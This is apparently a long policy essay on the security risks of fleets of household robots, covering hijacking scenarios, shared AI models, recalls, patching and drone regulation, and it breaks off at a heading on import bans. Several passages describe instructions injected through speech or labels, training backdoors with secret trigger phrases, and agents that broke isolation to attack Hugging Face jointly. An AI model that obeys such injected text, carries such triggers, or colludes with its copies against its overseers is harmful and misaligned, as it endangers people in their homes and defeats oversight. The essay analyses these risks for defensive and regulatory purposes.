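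Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the highways so emergency services can't get through, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be at direct risk from explosions, fire or chemicals. The country loses a significant part of its oil refining, and the attack disrupts a third of its container shipping. People also stop trusting robots, perhaps after robots have taken over much of the repair work and too few trained humans are left to do it.

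The worst version of this would require several things. The attacker would need artificial general intelligence. Millions of robots would have to be able to move around freely, handle objects skilfully and run such an AI model on their own computers. They would also have to share a weakness that let one attacker reach them, and the attack would have to succeed before the authorities regained control.

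The shared weakness is the easiest of these to believe, since SharkNinja's vacuums had one for months. Large numbers of robots physically capable of harm are much further off. Makers shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, and a software update can't add hands to a vacuum. But people keep expensive machines for years, and a robot that is harmless because its software is poor may become dangerous when better software arrives. If a government waits for robots to become skilful before regulating their hardware, millions of physically capable robots could already be in homes.

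Computing power inside the robot affects how an attack would end more than how it would start. If a robot depends on a remote server to decide what to do, shutting down the server also stops an attacker who is working through that server. A robot that can run the model onboard might keep following its last instructions after the shutdown. The onboard computing that keeps a robot like NEO working when it loses its connection would therefore make it harder to stop in a mass hijacking.

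The port attack relies mostly on vehicles and drones, which can cover long distances, and on explosives, which software cannot supply. It would also need hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines rather than millions. As with a botnet, large numbers matter mainly because they put more robots near the target. A maker's server would help an attacker more here than an ordinary botnet would, because it may hold customers' addresses and maps of their homes. It can also send orders only to the robots in one district, so that owners elsewhere notice nothing.

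Vermeer and colleagues at RAND worry especially about Chinese makers, because a Chinese company that dominated the American market could give its government access to robots in many homes and workplaces. If the government could order the company to send an update, it would not need to hack the robots. The possible uses they list include surveillance, sabotage and physical threats. The concern is reasonable given AGIBOT and Unitree's large share of the humanoid market, but it is about what a government could do. Vermeer and colleagues cite no case of a government using household robots this way.

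An earlier Unitree case shows how hard it is to prove intent. In 2025 two researchers found a remote-access service in the company's robots that customers had not been told about. They called it bad practice that people could see as malicious. But *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (Axios, 2025) reports that one of them, Andreas Makris, said they could not tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had just programmed carelessly. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, called the service a "direct national security threat." Intent matters less to an owner than to a court, because an intruder could use the access whatever the reason for it.

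In August 2026 the US government extended its restrictions on Chinese technology to robot vacuums and lawnmowers. Karl Bode, a harsh critic of the policy who writes for Techdirt, argues that the earlier ban on Chinese drones was trivially easy to get around and that well-funded regulators would protect consumers better. The Shark case supports part of his argument, because SharkNinja is American and its permissions were as badly set as DJI's. Excluding Chinese makers would reduce the risk that Beijing orders an update, but would barely change the risk that a stranger sends one to an American maker's fleet.

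### One AI model in a million homes

A million people might own robots with the same flaw if the robots all ran the same AI model. Disconnecting the robots from their maker would not remove the flaw, and it would also be present in an offline robot whose owner, such as a hobbyist, had downloaded the model.

Robots that share a flaw may still fail at different times. Suppose a flaw makes a robot do something dangerous in a situation that comes up at random in each home about once in 1,000 days. Of a million robots, about 1,000 would misbehave on a typical day, with a standard deviation of about 32. The accidents would be scattered, and the maker would probably hear about them on the first day. Suppose instead that the trigger is a sentence in a television advertisement, and that a tenth of the robots are in the room when it plays. Then 100,000 robots would misbehave within the same half-minute,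 with no earlier accidents to warn anyone.

In April 2017, a Burger King advertisement ended with an actor asking Google's voice assistant what a Whopper was. Google Home speakers near televisions began reading out a description of the burger. Because the speakers depended on Google's servers, Google was able to block the recording within hours, which it could not have done for an offline robot.

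Researchers measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. By the formula given earlier, any number of such agents is equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.68), so a million copies would be hardly better than ten. But those agents were all forecasting the same events. Robots in different kitchens see different things, which should make their everyday mistakes less correlated. An attacker would try to remove that variety by showing all the robots the same thing.

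Vermeer and colleagues point out that an attacker might be able to compromise future robots by sending malicious instructions, without installing any code. If a robot's model understands speech and reads signs, an instruction could arrive through a radio, a parcel label or a message the owner asks it to read aloud. An attacker could buy one robot, or download the model if its weights are open, and try millions of phrases in private until one worked. That phrase would probably work on every other robot running the same model. Security software that looks for suspicious programs might find nothing, since the robot would be running the software its maker intended.

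A flaw could also come from training. If a model learned to behave well only under the conditions its developers tested, all its copies might behave differently when those conditions changed. Someone with access to the training data might plant a response to a secret phrase. Owners would have no practical way to find either problem, and buying from a different brand would help only if that brand used a different model.

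One proposal in the RAND study is to keep artificial general intelligence out of robot controllers. Each robot would run a narrower system that could handle its own job and little else. This would limit what a bad instruction could achieve, because a controller that can only clean floors can't plan an attack. But makers such as 1X and Physical Intelligence are trying to build models that can do any household chore, and a customer who has paid $20,000 for a robot will expect that. The proposal also allows a general model to design the narrow controllers, in which case they might all inherit its mistakes.

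A shared model that reliably refused to hurt people would restrain intruders as well as owners, because even someone who could send commands to every robot would still have to overcome that refusal. The maker could also put all its effort into testing one model, whereas ten small makers might each test their own badly. These are good reasons to share a model that people have examined very thoroughly, but poor reasons to share a model just because it is the most capable that year.

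### Agents that act together

Copies of a model might also cause harm by cooperating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no person had told them to organise the attack. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that hundreds had joined the attack.

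The isolation failed, and a large number of agents then acted on the same target. People disagree about how to describe what the agents did, but who is right hardly matters for the safety of a fleet. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate Over AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about the agents as a series of "civilizations" that rose and fell, and that critics said this was building castles in the sky.

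It may not carry over to household robots, though. The OpenAI agents were working on similar tasks inside one company's computers and could exchange messages quickly. Robots in different homes have different chores, and one that left the house to join a group would be slow and easy to see. They also have little need to communicate with each other, so a maker could refuse to relay messages between them. A maker that let its robots share what they had learned would give up that protection for convenience. Copies of one model might also act together without exchanging messages, if the same event led each of them to the same decision.

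## Patches and recalls

A flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes every robot that has it or takes the remaining ones out of use. If the fault is on the maker's server, as it was with the Shark vacuums, the company can fix it for all its customers at once. A fault in the robots themselves takes more steps. Someone has to notice and report it, the maker has to develop a fix and tell the owners, the owners have to accept it, and somebody should then check that it works. Nearly every step leaves some robots unfixed, and at most steps the problem gets worse when there are a million owners.

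### From the first report to the last unit

Suppose a humanoid robot's hand sometimes fails to let go of what it is holding. A maker that receives records from every robot might see the pattern after a few dozen incidents. If the robots are offline, the maker has to wait for complaints, and an owner with only a bruised wrist may never make one.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles dangerous defects in household goods. Officials at its *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017) explained that the agency and a company negotiate a plan for the company to stop sales, alert shops and known customers, and offer a refund, replacement or repair. The agency can order a recall, but it hardly ever does. In the cases officials had analysed, only 46% of reports led to a recall, partly because some products posed little or no hazard.

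The company then has to find the owners, and it often doesn't know who they are. It can search its online orders, warranty registrations and requests for spare parts, but someone who paid cash in a shop may appear in none of these. Owners of connected robots are easier to reach, because they normally have an account and the company can put a warning in the app.

Owners who hear about a recall may still decide that the remedy is too much trouble. According to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Too much to recall*, more than half of one year's recalls that offered refunds made customers go through unnecessary, time-consuming steps. Some companies required customers to return the product to get a refund of $2 or $3. Shipping a 66-pound humanoid would be much harder, and an owner who relies on the robot to get dressed may keep using it with a hand that occasionally sticks rather than go three weeks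 without help.

Checking the result is the weakest step in a recall of ordinary products. When the remedy is a repair kit, CPSC knows how many people asked for one but not how many installed it. A connected robot can report which software it runs, so its maker can count the robots that have installed an update. The maker would still need tests or injury reports to learn whether the update fixed the fault.

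### How many recalled products get fixed

The correction rate is the share of recalled units that the company has repaired, replaced or refunded. CPSC staff calculated an overall rate of 65% for 865 closed cases, but that included units still in warehouses and shops, which are easy to collect. For units that consumers already had, the rate was about 6%. At the agency's recall effectiveness workshop, staff dated the cases to fiscal years 2013 to 2016, but the agency's later summary, Williams (2018), *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, gives the years as 2014 to 2016.

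| Recalled units | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| All units, including unsold ones | 65% |
| All units with consumers | 6% |
| With consumers, price under $20 | 4% |
| With consumers, price $10,000 or more | 32% |
| With consumers, after a press release | 6% |
| With consumers, after direct notice to virtually all of them | 50% |

A home robot at NEO's price would be in the top price band, where owners still left about two-thirds of units uncorrected. Notifying owners directly seems to help more than a high price does, though companies that can contact all their customers probably differ in other ways too.

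The most encouraging cases were two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help. Each recall covered roughly 200,000 transmitters. The companies could contact every customer, the danger was obvious, and the correction rates were very high. People who depend on a care robot might respond just as readily, at least if they could get a replacement while they waited.

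Higher-risk products had lower correction rates than those with little or no hazard. In three of the cases, someone died after the company announced the recall.

More recent figures for children's products are better but still low. The charity Kids in Danger requested progress reports for 96 recalls from 2022 and received 34 with at least nine months of usable data. *Recall Reality* (2024), its report, gives an average correction rate of 22% for units in consumers' hands. Individual recalls ranged from 0% to 100%. The report gives the average for all units, including unsold ones, as 46% in one place and 43% in another.

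The sample probably leaves out the recalls that matter most. Companies used a legal right to withhold data from the public in 23 of the other cases, and these recalls were on average 4.7 times as large as those with usable reports. The charity could get 17 months of reports on a recall of 84 toy mirrors, but none on a recall of 2.22 million baby rockers.

The correction rate has critics. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) that CPSC used no other measure of whether a recall had worked. Someone who hears that a cheap toaster is dangerous may throw it away, which removes the hazard but counts as a failure. Chuck Samuels, a lawyer who attended the workshop, said of the measure, "It's specific and it's wrong." He wanted CPSC to estimate how many of the recalled products people were still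 using. CPSC also noted in a report to Congress that some owners stop using a recalled product or use it more carefully.

These objections are fair, and the share of recalled products that remain in dangerous use is surely well below 94%. But few people will throw away a $20,000 robot. They are more likely to sell it, and the buyer may never hear of the recall. The data also have gaps that could hide failures. GAO found that only 61% of companies had filed more than three-quarters of their required monthly reports.

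### Cars and the Takata airbags

Cars are a better guide to expensive robots because governments register car owners. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. A carmaker must notify owners within 60 days of filing a recall, according to NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026). If no remedy exists yet, it must send an interim notice and then a second one when the remedy is ready. Among recalls from 2021 to 2025 that the agency classed as having a lengthy remedy, Hyundai's took an average of 126 days from filing until a fix was available.

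The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, puts the average recall completion rate for passenger vehicles at 75%. The rate is 83% for newer vehicles, 44% for those 5 to 10 years old, and lower still for older ones. A participant at an earlier CPSC meeting on recalls gave an overall figure of about 72%. Registration therefore seems to help a great deal, but about a quarter of recalled cars still go unrepaired.

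NHTSA has calculated completion rates from each carmaker's fifth quarterly report after the remedy becomes available, so owners have had more than a year to respond. An attacker who knew of a security flaw in a robot would not wait that long to exploit it. In its *2025 annual recall completion rates*, the agency also warns against comparing one recall or manufacturer with another, because parts shortages and vehicle age affect the results. Comparing cars with robots requires at least as much caution.

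The effect of age is worrying for robots because a humanoid might last ten years and pass through several homes while its maker still has only the first buyer's email address. Older robots are also likely to belong to people with less money, who would find it hardest to go without them during a repair.

*Recalls Hit 28 Million Vehicles In 2025* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that vehicle recall completion rates rose significantly last year, even though more vehicles were affected. Digital Dealer adds that airbag recalls covered 404,337 vehicles in 2025, far fewer than at the height of the Takata crisis.

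The Japanese company Takata supplied airbags to many competing carmakers. Its inflators used a chemical that could break down after years of heat and humidity, and the airbag might then explode in a minor crash and spray metal fragments at the driver. Carmakers recalled about 67 million Takata airbags in the United States alone, and the defect killed more than two dozen people there. This was a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier, because a different brand of car was no safer if it contained the same part.

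Factories could not make enough replacement airbags for everyone at once, so NHTSA ranked the vehicles by risk and put older cars in hot, humid states first. Carmakers sent repeated letters, telephoned owners and sent people to knock on doors. Years later, several carmakers were still telling the remaining owners not to drive their cars until a dealer had replaced the airbag. If a million robots needed new hands, parts could run short whether households or one company owned the robots, but a company could put the most dangerous ones in storage while it waited.

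### Recalls by software update

Software updates can remove most of the work of a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in the United States because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The company sent the fix as an over-the-air update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Carmakers that used Takata airbags had spent years on each batch of repairs of a similar size.

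In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, after further crashes involving cars that had received it. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. A million robots might likewise all report having the latest software even though many of their owners had turned off the new safety setting.

Recalls of driverless taxis are the closest thing so far to recalls of capable robots. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, recalled 950 cars in November 2023 after one of them struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 taxis because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo controlled every car, so it didn't have to persuade owners to accept the fix, and it had already updated the whole fleet when it filed the recall. But the school district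 in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the company changed its software. Central control can bring a recall's completion rate close to 100%, even if the fix doesn't fully work.

Some makers of home robots already install patches without waiting for the owner's approval. DJI deployed its February patches for the Romo vacuum automatically (Tatar, 2026, *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*). This is probably the right default for urgent security fixes, since most people will never look for one. But it also lets the maker change a robot without asking, and it exposes owners to the dangers of a compromised update.

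### The robots that never get the patch

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the owners who never respond matter so much. Suppose a maker releases a security patch for a million robots. Of the 800,000 whose owners install updates, half of those still unpatched get the patch every 30 days. The other 200,000 never get it, because their owners have disconnected them, lost the password or chosen to ignore updates.

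The number of vulnerable robots after *t* days is

V(t) = 800,000 × 2^(−t/30) + 200,000

| Days after the patch | First group still waiting | Never patched | Total vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 60 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 120 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| 365 | About 170 | 200,000 | About 200,000 |

One way to measure the danger is to count exposed robot-days, one for each day a vulnerable robot stays unpatched. Under this schedule, a robot in the first group stays unpatched for an average of 30 ÷ ln 2, or about 43 days, so the group adds about 35 million robot-days in the first year. The second group is a quarter of the size but adds 200,000 × 365, or 73 million. It adds another 73 million in the second year, while the first group adds almost nothing.

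If the maker doubled the speed at which the first group installed the patch, it would save about 17 million robot-days in the first year. Moving half of the second group into the first would save about 32 million. Finding out why some people don't install updates is therefore more useful than reminding those who already do, though it is harder.

Delay before the patch exists can add just as much exposure. All million robots are vulnerable while the maker works on it, so each day adds a million robot-days. A delay of 108 days adds as much exposure as both groups together accumulate in the first year after release. Central repair therefore has little advantage if the company that controls it is slow to act. SharkNinja took 141 days to correct its server.

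Exposed robot-days are a reasonable measure of risk when each hijacked robot does separate harm. For a coordinated attack, the number of robots vulnerable at once matters more. If a catastrophe takes 500,000 hijacked robots, the patch removes the danger after about 42 days, because an attacker can no longer reach that many through this flaw. If 100,000 are enough, the danger never goes away. A government trying to prevent mass hijackings could therefore work out how many unpatched robots it can tolerate and require makers to get below that number, which is more useful than a target for the average completion rate.

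A company that owned all million robots could withdraw the last 200,000 from service. A maker could do something similar to robots it had sold by refusing to connect them to its servers until they had the patch. Owners would resent this, some with good reason, but it would let the maker deal with neglected robots without entering anyone's home. Blocking server access would not help against a worm that spreads over Bluetooth.

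### Known flaws without a known fix

The calculation assumes that a patch exists, but for many robot flaws there may not be one. The best evidence is the hackers' database mentioned earlier, which went online on 2 December 2026. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the DEF CON conference, built it with help from the security company VicOne. It covers drones and AI software as well as robots. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., 127 of the 255 records specific to robots (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix by 16 November, compared with 90% for AI software.

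Some of the other 128 flaws may have undocumented fixes. The count also weights a flaw in a rare research robot the same as one in a popular vacuum, so it cannot show what share of the robots in use are vulnerable. Still, a difference of 40 percentage points is too large to dismiss. One likely reason for it is that AI software developers can often fix a single program for everybody, whereas a robot maker has to test a change on each model.

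An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws over a network without logging in or relying on a mistake by the owner. The group itself judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but this doesn't mean that anyone has used them to injure someone.

Even professional owners can be left waiting for a patch. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has disclosed three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch through its cameras or trigger its emergency stop without a password. Another flaw could let an attacker cut off the real operator and keep control. INCIBE wrote in its advisory that "no solution has been reported at this time." An army can keep strangers away from its robots better than most families can, but it depends just as much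 on the manufacturer to fix them.

Owners must also install a fix once it is confirmed. If half of the flaws in a set of equally common robots had fixes and owners installed 80% of those fixes, they would remove only 40% of the flaws.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI is making the first step, discovery, much faster. The same week the database launched, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, showed Claude finding logic bugs. Logic bugs make software do the wrong thing without crashing, as when a robot accepts a command from the wrong account. Older automated tools often miss them.

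Claude found new flaws as well as old ones. The new ones included a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips, and one in macOS that let any user of a computer take full control of it. Developers have patched both. Claude also found more than a hundred errors in the part of Linux that checks small programs before the core of the system runs them. Many robots run Linux, but a Linux fix does not reach them directly. A chip supplier may have to adopt it first, and the robot maker then has to test it before an owner can install it.

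AI helps defenders most by letting a maker search its own software for flaws before it sells any robots. A flaw removed at that stage never exposes a robot in use, and the fix doesn't require owners' cooperation. The benefit is smaller for robots already in homes. Suppose a maker can fix and test 20 flaws a month, and AI raises the number of valid reports from 10 a month to 100. The list of unfixed flaws then grows by 80 a month until the maker works faster or there are no more flaws to find. AI can write many of the fixes too, but someone still has to run slow physical tests to check, for example, that a robot with new motor software doesn't drop a kettle.

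Attackers can compare the old software with the new to learn what the maker changed, and often how to attack a robot that has not yet updated. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. In the example above, if attackers needed 60 days to turn the patch into a working attack, 400,000 robots would still be vulnerable. If AI let them do it in one day, about 982,000 would be.

Makers could respond by shortening the 30 days. Automatic updates might reach most connected robots within a day or two, though some robots get them later if the maker releases them in stages, as CrowdStrike now does. A maker has to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of a late one, and faster attackers make a late one riskier. A sensible compromise would be to test an urgent patch on a few thousand robots for several hours and then send it to the rest.

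Defenders also get the best models first. AISI found in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyberattack ability. If a maker used the best closed model to find a flaw and released a patch immediately, a four-month lead would be enough time to patch 750,000 of the million robots in the example. The other 250,000 would still be vulnerable when the same ability became freely available, and 200,000 of those would stay vulnerable. The lead does not help a maker that does not use it, or owners whose maker refuses to accept reports of flaws, as Hypershell did.

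Faster discovery of flaws probably favours makers that can write a patch quickly and deliver it to nearly every robot. It is bad for robots with slow makers or unresponsive owners, which were often protected only because nobody had looked for their flaws. This is an argument for central control over updates, although the same AI could help an attacker break into the update system.

### Robots that outlive their maker

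A robot can permanently stop receiving patches even if nobody is careless, because its maker may go bankrupt, stop supporting an old model or sell the business. If the maker of a million connected robots closed and someone then discovered a new flaw, the fleet would accumulate 365 million exposed robot-days a year, more than three times the first-year total in the example with a patch.

Home robot companies fail fairly often. Embodied, which sold an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, announced in late 2024 that it was closing. Moxie relied on the company's servers for its conversations, so it would stop talking when they shut down. Embodied then released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home. This kept some of the robots useful but left each family responsible for security that the company had previously handled.

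Neato, which made robot vacuums, closed in 2023. Its parent company, Vorwerk, promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years, but after little more than two it announced that the service would end. Owners lost the app and the schedules but could still start a vacuum by pressing the button on top. The shutdown also made the vacuums much harder to hijack, because they no longer accepted commands over the internet.

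A bankruptcy can also transfer control of a fleet without any owner agreeing to it. iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, had sold tens of millions of robots when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, took it over and so gained control of the company that can update customers' vacuums. Continued support is usually better for security than none, and nothing suggests that Picea has misused the access. But anyone who chose a Roomba to avoid Chinese control would have lost that protection in the takeover.

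Abandoned robots are also at risk if they keep trying to contact a server that no longer exists. If the maker's domain name expires, a stranger could register it and receive those connections. A well-designed robot would reject software without the maker's digital signature, but it might still send camera images or accept ordinary commands. A liquidator might also sell the signing keys with the maker's other assets, which would let the buyer update the whole fleet.

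Takata's bankruptcy in 2017 did less damage than it might have because carmakers remained responsible for replacing its airbags. Most home robots have no second company with that responsibility. A maker that is closing could send one last update that turns off remote commands and leaves only the controls on the robot itself. The company would have to write, test and send the update while it still had the staff, so it would need to start well before its money ran out. Robots switched off at the time would miss the update.

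## What drone regulation shows about tracing and restricting owners

If a robot's maker has gone out of business, or its owner has taken it offline, the owner may be the only person a government can hold responsible. Consumer drones are the best guide to how well that works, because governments have tried to supervise very large numbers of them in private hands. There are more cars, but police who stop a car usually find the driver inside, while a drone's operator may be a mile away.

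### Registration and safety tests

In the United States, anyone who flies a drone for work must register it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Hobbyists must too, unless their drones weigh less than 250 grams. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 registrations as of November 2025.

That total counts both drones and people. Commercial operators register each drone separately and account for 453,635 of the entries. A hobbyist registers once and puts the same number on every drone, so the 371,334 recreational registrations could represent far more machines. The rest are paper registrations, typically for drones above 55 pounds. The registry can help police find an owner if they already have the number, but the government can't use it to count drones.

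It also leaves out everyone who hasn't registered. The trade site DroneXL (2026) considers the recreational figure almost certainly too low, because many hobbyists don't know about the requirement or don't bother. The FAA had issued 1,226,168 certificates for its recreational safety test, more than three times the number of registered hobbyists. Noncompliance doesn't explain the whole gap, because the certificate never expires while a registration lasts three years, and owners of very light drones need the test but not the registration.

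The recreational drone test is free and online, and it lets people correct their wrong answers, so everyone who finishes it passes. Commercial pilots take a supervised exam for their certificate, which 481,760 people held in November 2025. The recreational test probably prevents some honest mistakes, but neither test does anything to stop someone who means harm.

Registration should be easier for connected robots than for drones. An owner normally needs an account before the robot will work, so the maker could register the robot automatically when somebody first switches it on. Keeping the record correct after a resale would be harder, and an offline robot could drop out of the record.

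### Remote ID and the police who have to read it

Remote ID is a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. Drones with the system built in also broadcast the controller's position, which is what an officer most needs in order to speak to the person flying. The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive it. It contains a number instead of a name, and only authorised officials can look up the number in the FAA's records. This is a reasonable compromise between tracing and privacy.

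Owners are most likely to comply when they don't have to do anything. Makers build Remote ID into most new drones, but owners of older ones must buy and attach a separate module. Rupprecht Law, an American firm that advises drone operators, checked the registered aircraft of four makers, including DJI, and found that 4,612 of them (61.83%) appeared not to comply. Operators whose drones lacked built-in Remote ID had hardly ever added a module. These figures imply that the firm checked only about 7,500 aircraft, so it must have left out nearly all of DJI's small consumer drones. The check probably covered mainly heavy crop sprayers, so the 62% is not a reliable estimate for drones in general.

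The best evidence of what ordinary operators do comes from A83, an FAA-funded study. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and three other institutions gathered Remote ID signals from 166 sensors at 64 locations. According to DroneXL, nearly half of the readings came from hovering drones, and 92.6% of flights stayed within half a nautical mile (926 metres) of the operator.

Many of these operators still flew too high. The FAA divides the airspace around airports into squares and sets a maximum altitude for quick approval in each. In the mapped areas, 58% of flights went above the limit for their square. Some of the operators may have had special permission, which takes longer to get, but it is unlikely that most did. All of these drones were broadcasting their identity at the time, because the sensors could not detect drones without Remote ID. Operators of drones without it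 may well be less careful.

An earlier study found worse behaviour, but its sample was much smaller, so a comparison is risky. General Aviation News (2020) reported that only 19 of the 271 detected flights had the FAA's approval for that time and place, and about a third were above the legal altitude. Approval has since become routine for many operators. The FAA granted 688,716 authorisations in the first eleven months of 2025, or about 2,000 a day.

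A drone's Remote ID signal helps only if someone receives it and can act on it. The Remote ID requirement had been in force for months when GAO's *Drones* (2024) reported that the state, local and tribal police forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. GAO also reported that locating the operator was one of their biggest difficulties, and that a local force might not have the equipment to read a drone's signal.

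Progress since 2024 has been slow. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users retrieve registration details, and in March 2026 it demonstrated a related app to police at a conference in Virginia. The Department of Homeland Security can use the FAA's data, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. Homeland Security had expected to finish its own app for police by August 2025, but GAO got no immediate answer when it asked about the app in January 2026.

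The broadcast's short range is another weakness. Companies that want to fly many drones over long distances told GAO that they need live data from a network, such as the mobile phone system. A network could also let police follow a drone across a city. But whoever ran the network would have a record of every flight. A similar network for household robots would give its operator a record of what millions of people's machines were doing at home.

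### The drone that hit a firefighting aircraft

The number of drone incidents near aircraft is uncertain because most reports come from pilots who glimpsed something at high speed. The FAA recorded 1,860 sightings in a year, according to Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent*. In April 2026 a United Airlines crew approaching San Diego reported hitting a drone at 3,000 feet, but neither the airline nor the FAA found physical evidence.

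A drone hit a Super Scooper firefighting plane near Los Angeles on 9 January 2025, when the FAA had closed the airspace around the Palisades Fire to drones. Flying's *Pilot of Drone That Grounded Blaze-Battling ‘Super Scooper’ Pleads Guilty* reports that a 56-year-old computer game developer launched the drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. He flew it more than 1.5 miles towards the fire and lost sight of it.

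The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a plane that scoops water from a lake or the sea and drops it on fires. The two crew members were unhurt, but the drone made a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing. All firefighting aircraft at the Palisades Fire stopped flying for a time. The plane, owned by the government of Quebec, was out of service for about five days, according to Winton and Fry.

The FBI led the search for the operator, with help from the FAA, the Department of Transportation and two fire departments. According to news reports at the time, agents had recovered pieces of the drone and were using them to trace its owner. It is unclear whether Remote ID data helped. About three weeks after the crash, prosecutors announced that the operator had agreed to plead guilty.

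The man whose drone hit a firefighting plane during the Palisades Fire admitted unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour. In September 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025).

The investigation succeeded by a court's standards, but it took five agencies weeks to trace one drone, even with its wreckage in a damaged plane. Investigators could not do the same for a thousand robots that misbehaved on one afternoon. Punishment also came too late to keep the planes in the air, which is the main limit on tracing as a protection against catastrophe. Tracing can deter people who expect to be alive and free afterwards, and it can stop repeat offenders, but it can't undo the harm from a single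 terrible act.

### DJI takes down its virtual fences

Geofencing, by contrast, is supposed to stop a flight before it does harm. The drone compares its satellite position with a map and will not fly into restricted areas. DJI, which makes most of the world's consumer drones, had voluntarily built this into its products, with restricted zones covering places such as airports, prisons and government buildings.

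On 13 January 2025, four days after the collision near Los Angeles, DJI removed its flight restrictions in the United States. It replaced its own maps with official FAA data and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app warns the operator but no longer prevents the flight (DJI, 2025). DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier, according to Newsshooter, so the US change was not a reaction to the fire.

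DJI argued that operators should decide where to fly because the law holds them responsible. This argument has some merit, since a company has no obvious right to decide where people may fly, and a firm block can delay a fire crew that has permission. DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, added that Remote ID, which did not exist when DJI introduced geofencing, gives authorities "the tools needed to enforce existing rules", as quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. But GAO had reported seven months earlier that many police forces did not know how to use those tools.

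DroneXL links the 58% of flights above the altitude limits to the loss of geofencing. The link is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it, because nobody has published the same measurement for the period before the change. DJI's old zones also didn't exactly match the FAA's altitude squares.

For household robots, the most important thing about this episode is that one company, DJI, made the decision. Hundreds of thousands of Americans owned the drones, but DJI had limited where they could fly, without any law requiring it, and then removed the limits through its apps. More than 96% of the drones that A83 detected were DJI's. American drones are therefore a poor example of widely spread control, and are closer to the arrangement in which households own the machines and a single maker sets the limits.

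A determined owner could get past even firm limits. In November 2024, a man flew a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California around the time of a rocket launch. Investigators found that he had searched online for the flying rules there and exchanged messages about software hacks for altitude limits, according to AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*. He was sentenced to four months in jail. Unlike most places, the base had its own equipment for detecting drones.

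### Classes by weight and speed

European regulators put more of the burden on the drone's design. The EU's "open category" covers flights that need no individual permission, and each new drone sold for it has a class label. Operators may fly light drones near strangers but must keep heavy ones away from them.

| EU class | Main limit | Distance from people not involved in the flight |
|---|---|---|
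| C0 | Under 250 g and 19 metres per second | May pass over individuals but not crowds |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or a low enough impact energy | Should avoid passing over anyone |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | 30 metres, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode |
| C3 and C4 | Under 25 kg | 150 metres from residential and similar areas |

Most drones in the C1, C2 and C3 classes also need Remote ID and a function that warns the operator about restricted areas. As in the United States, the rules do not generally require a function that keeps the drone out of those areas.

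On 1 January 2026, Britain introduced its own similar labels, UK0 to UK6, and lowered the drone weight at which a flyer must pass the online test from 250 grams to 100. New drones in most of the labelled classes had to use Remote ID immediately, while many older drones with cameras have until 2028. The test requirement now covers drones that makers had designed to weigh 249 grams, just under the limit in several countries. One of them, DJI's Mini 4 Pro, made up 19% of the drones that A83 detected.

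Designing to the threshold did some good, since a 249-gram drone does less damage when it falls on somebody. The physics is simple. A moving object's kinetic energy is

E = ½mv²

where *m* is its mass in kilograms and *v* its speed in metres per second. A C0 drone at its limits has ½ × 0.25 × 19², or about 45 joules. A 30-kilogram NEO walking at 1 metre per second has only 15 joules, a third as much as the lightest class of drone. By this measure it would be one of the safest machines on sale.

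But a weight and speed class, like the limits on robots' speed and force discussed earlier, would do little against deliberate misuse. The American exemption for toy drones is a better model. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, a drone must weigh less than 150 grams and have no camera, microphone, satellite positioning, network connection or attachment point for a payload, among other conditions. These conditions cover what the machine can do and who could connect to it remotely. A regulator could define a low-risk class of robots in the same way, for instance by exempting those that have no network link and can't grip tools, though few general-purpose home robots would qualify.

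### Import bans

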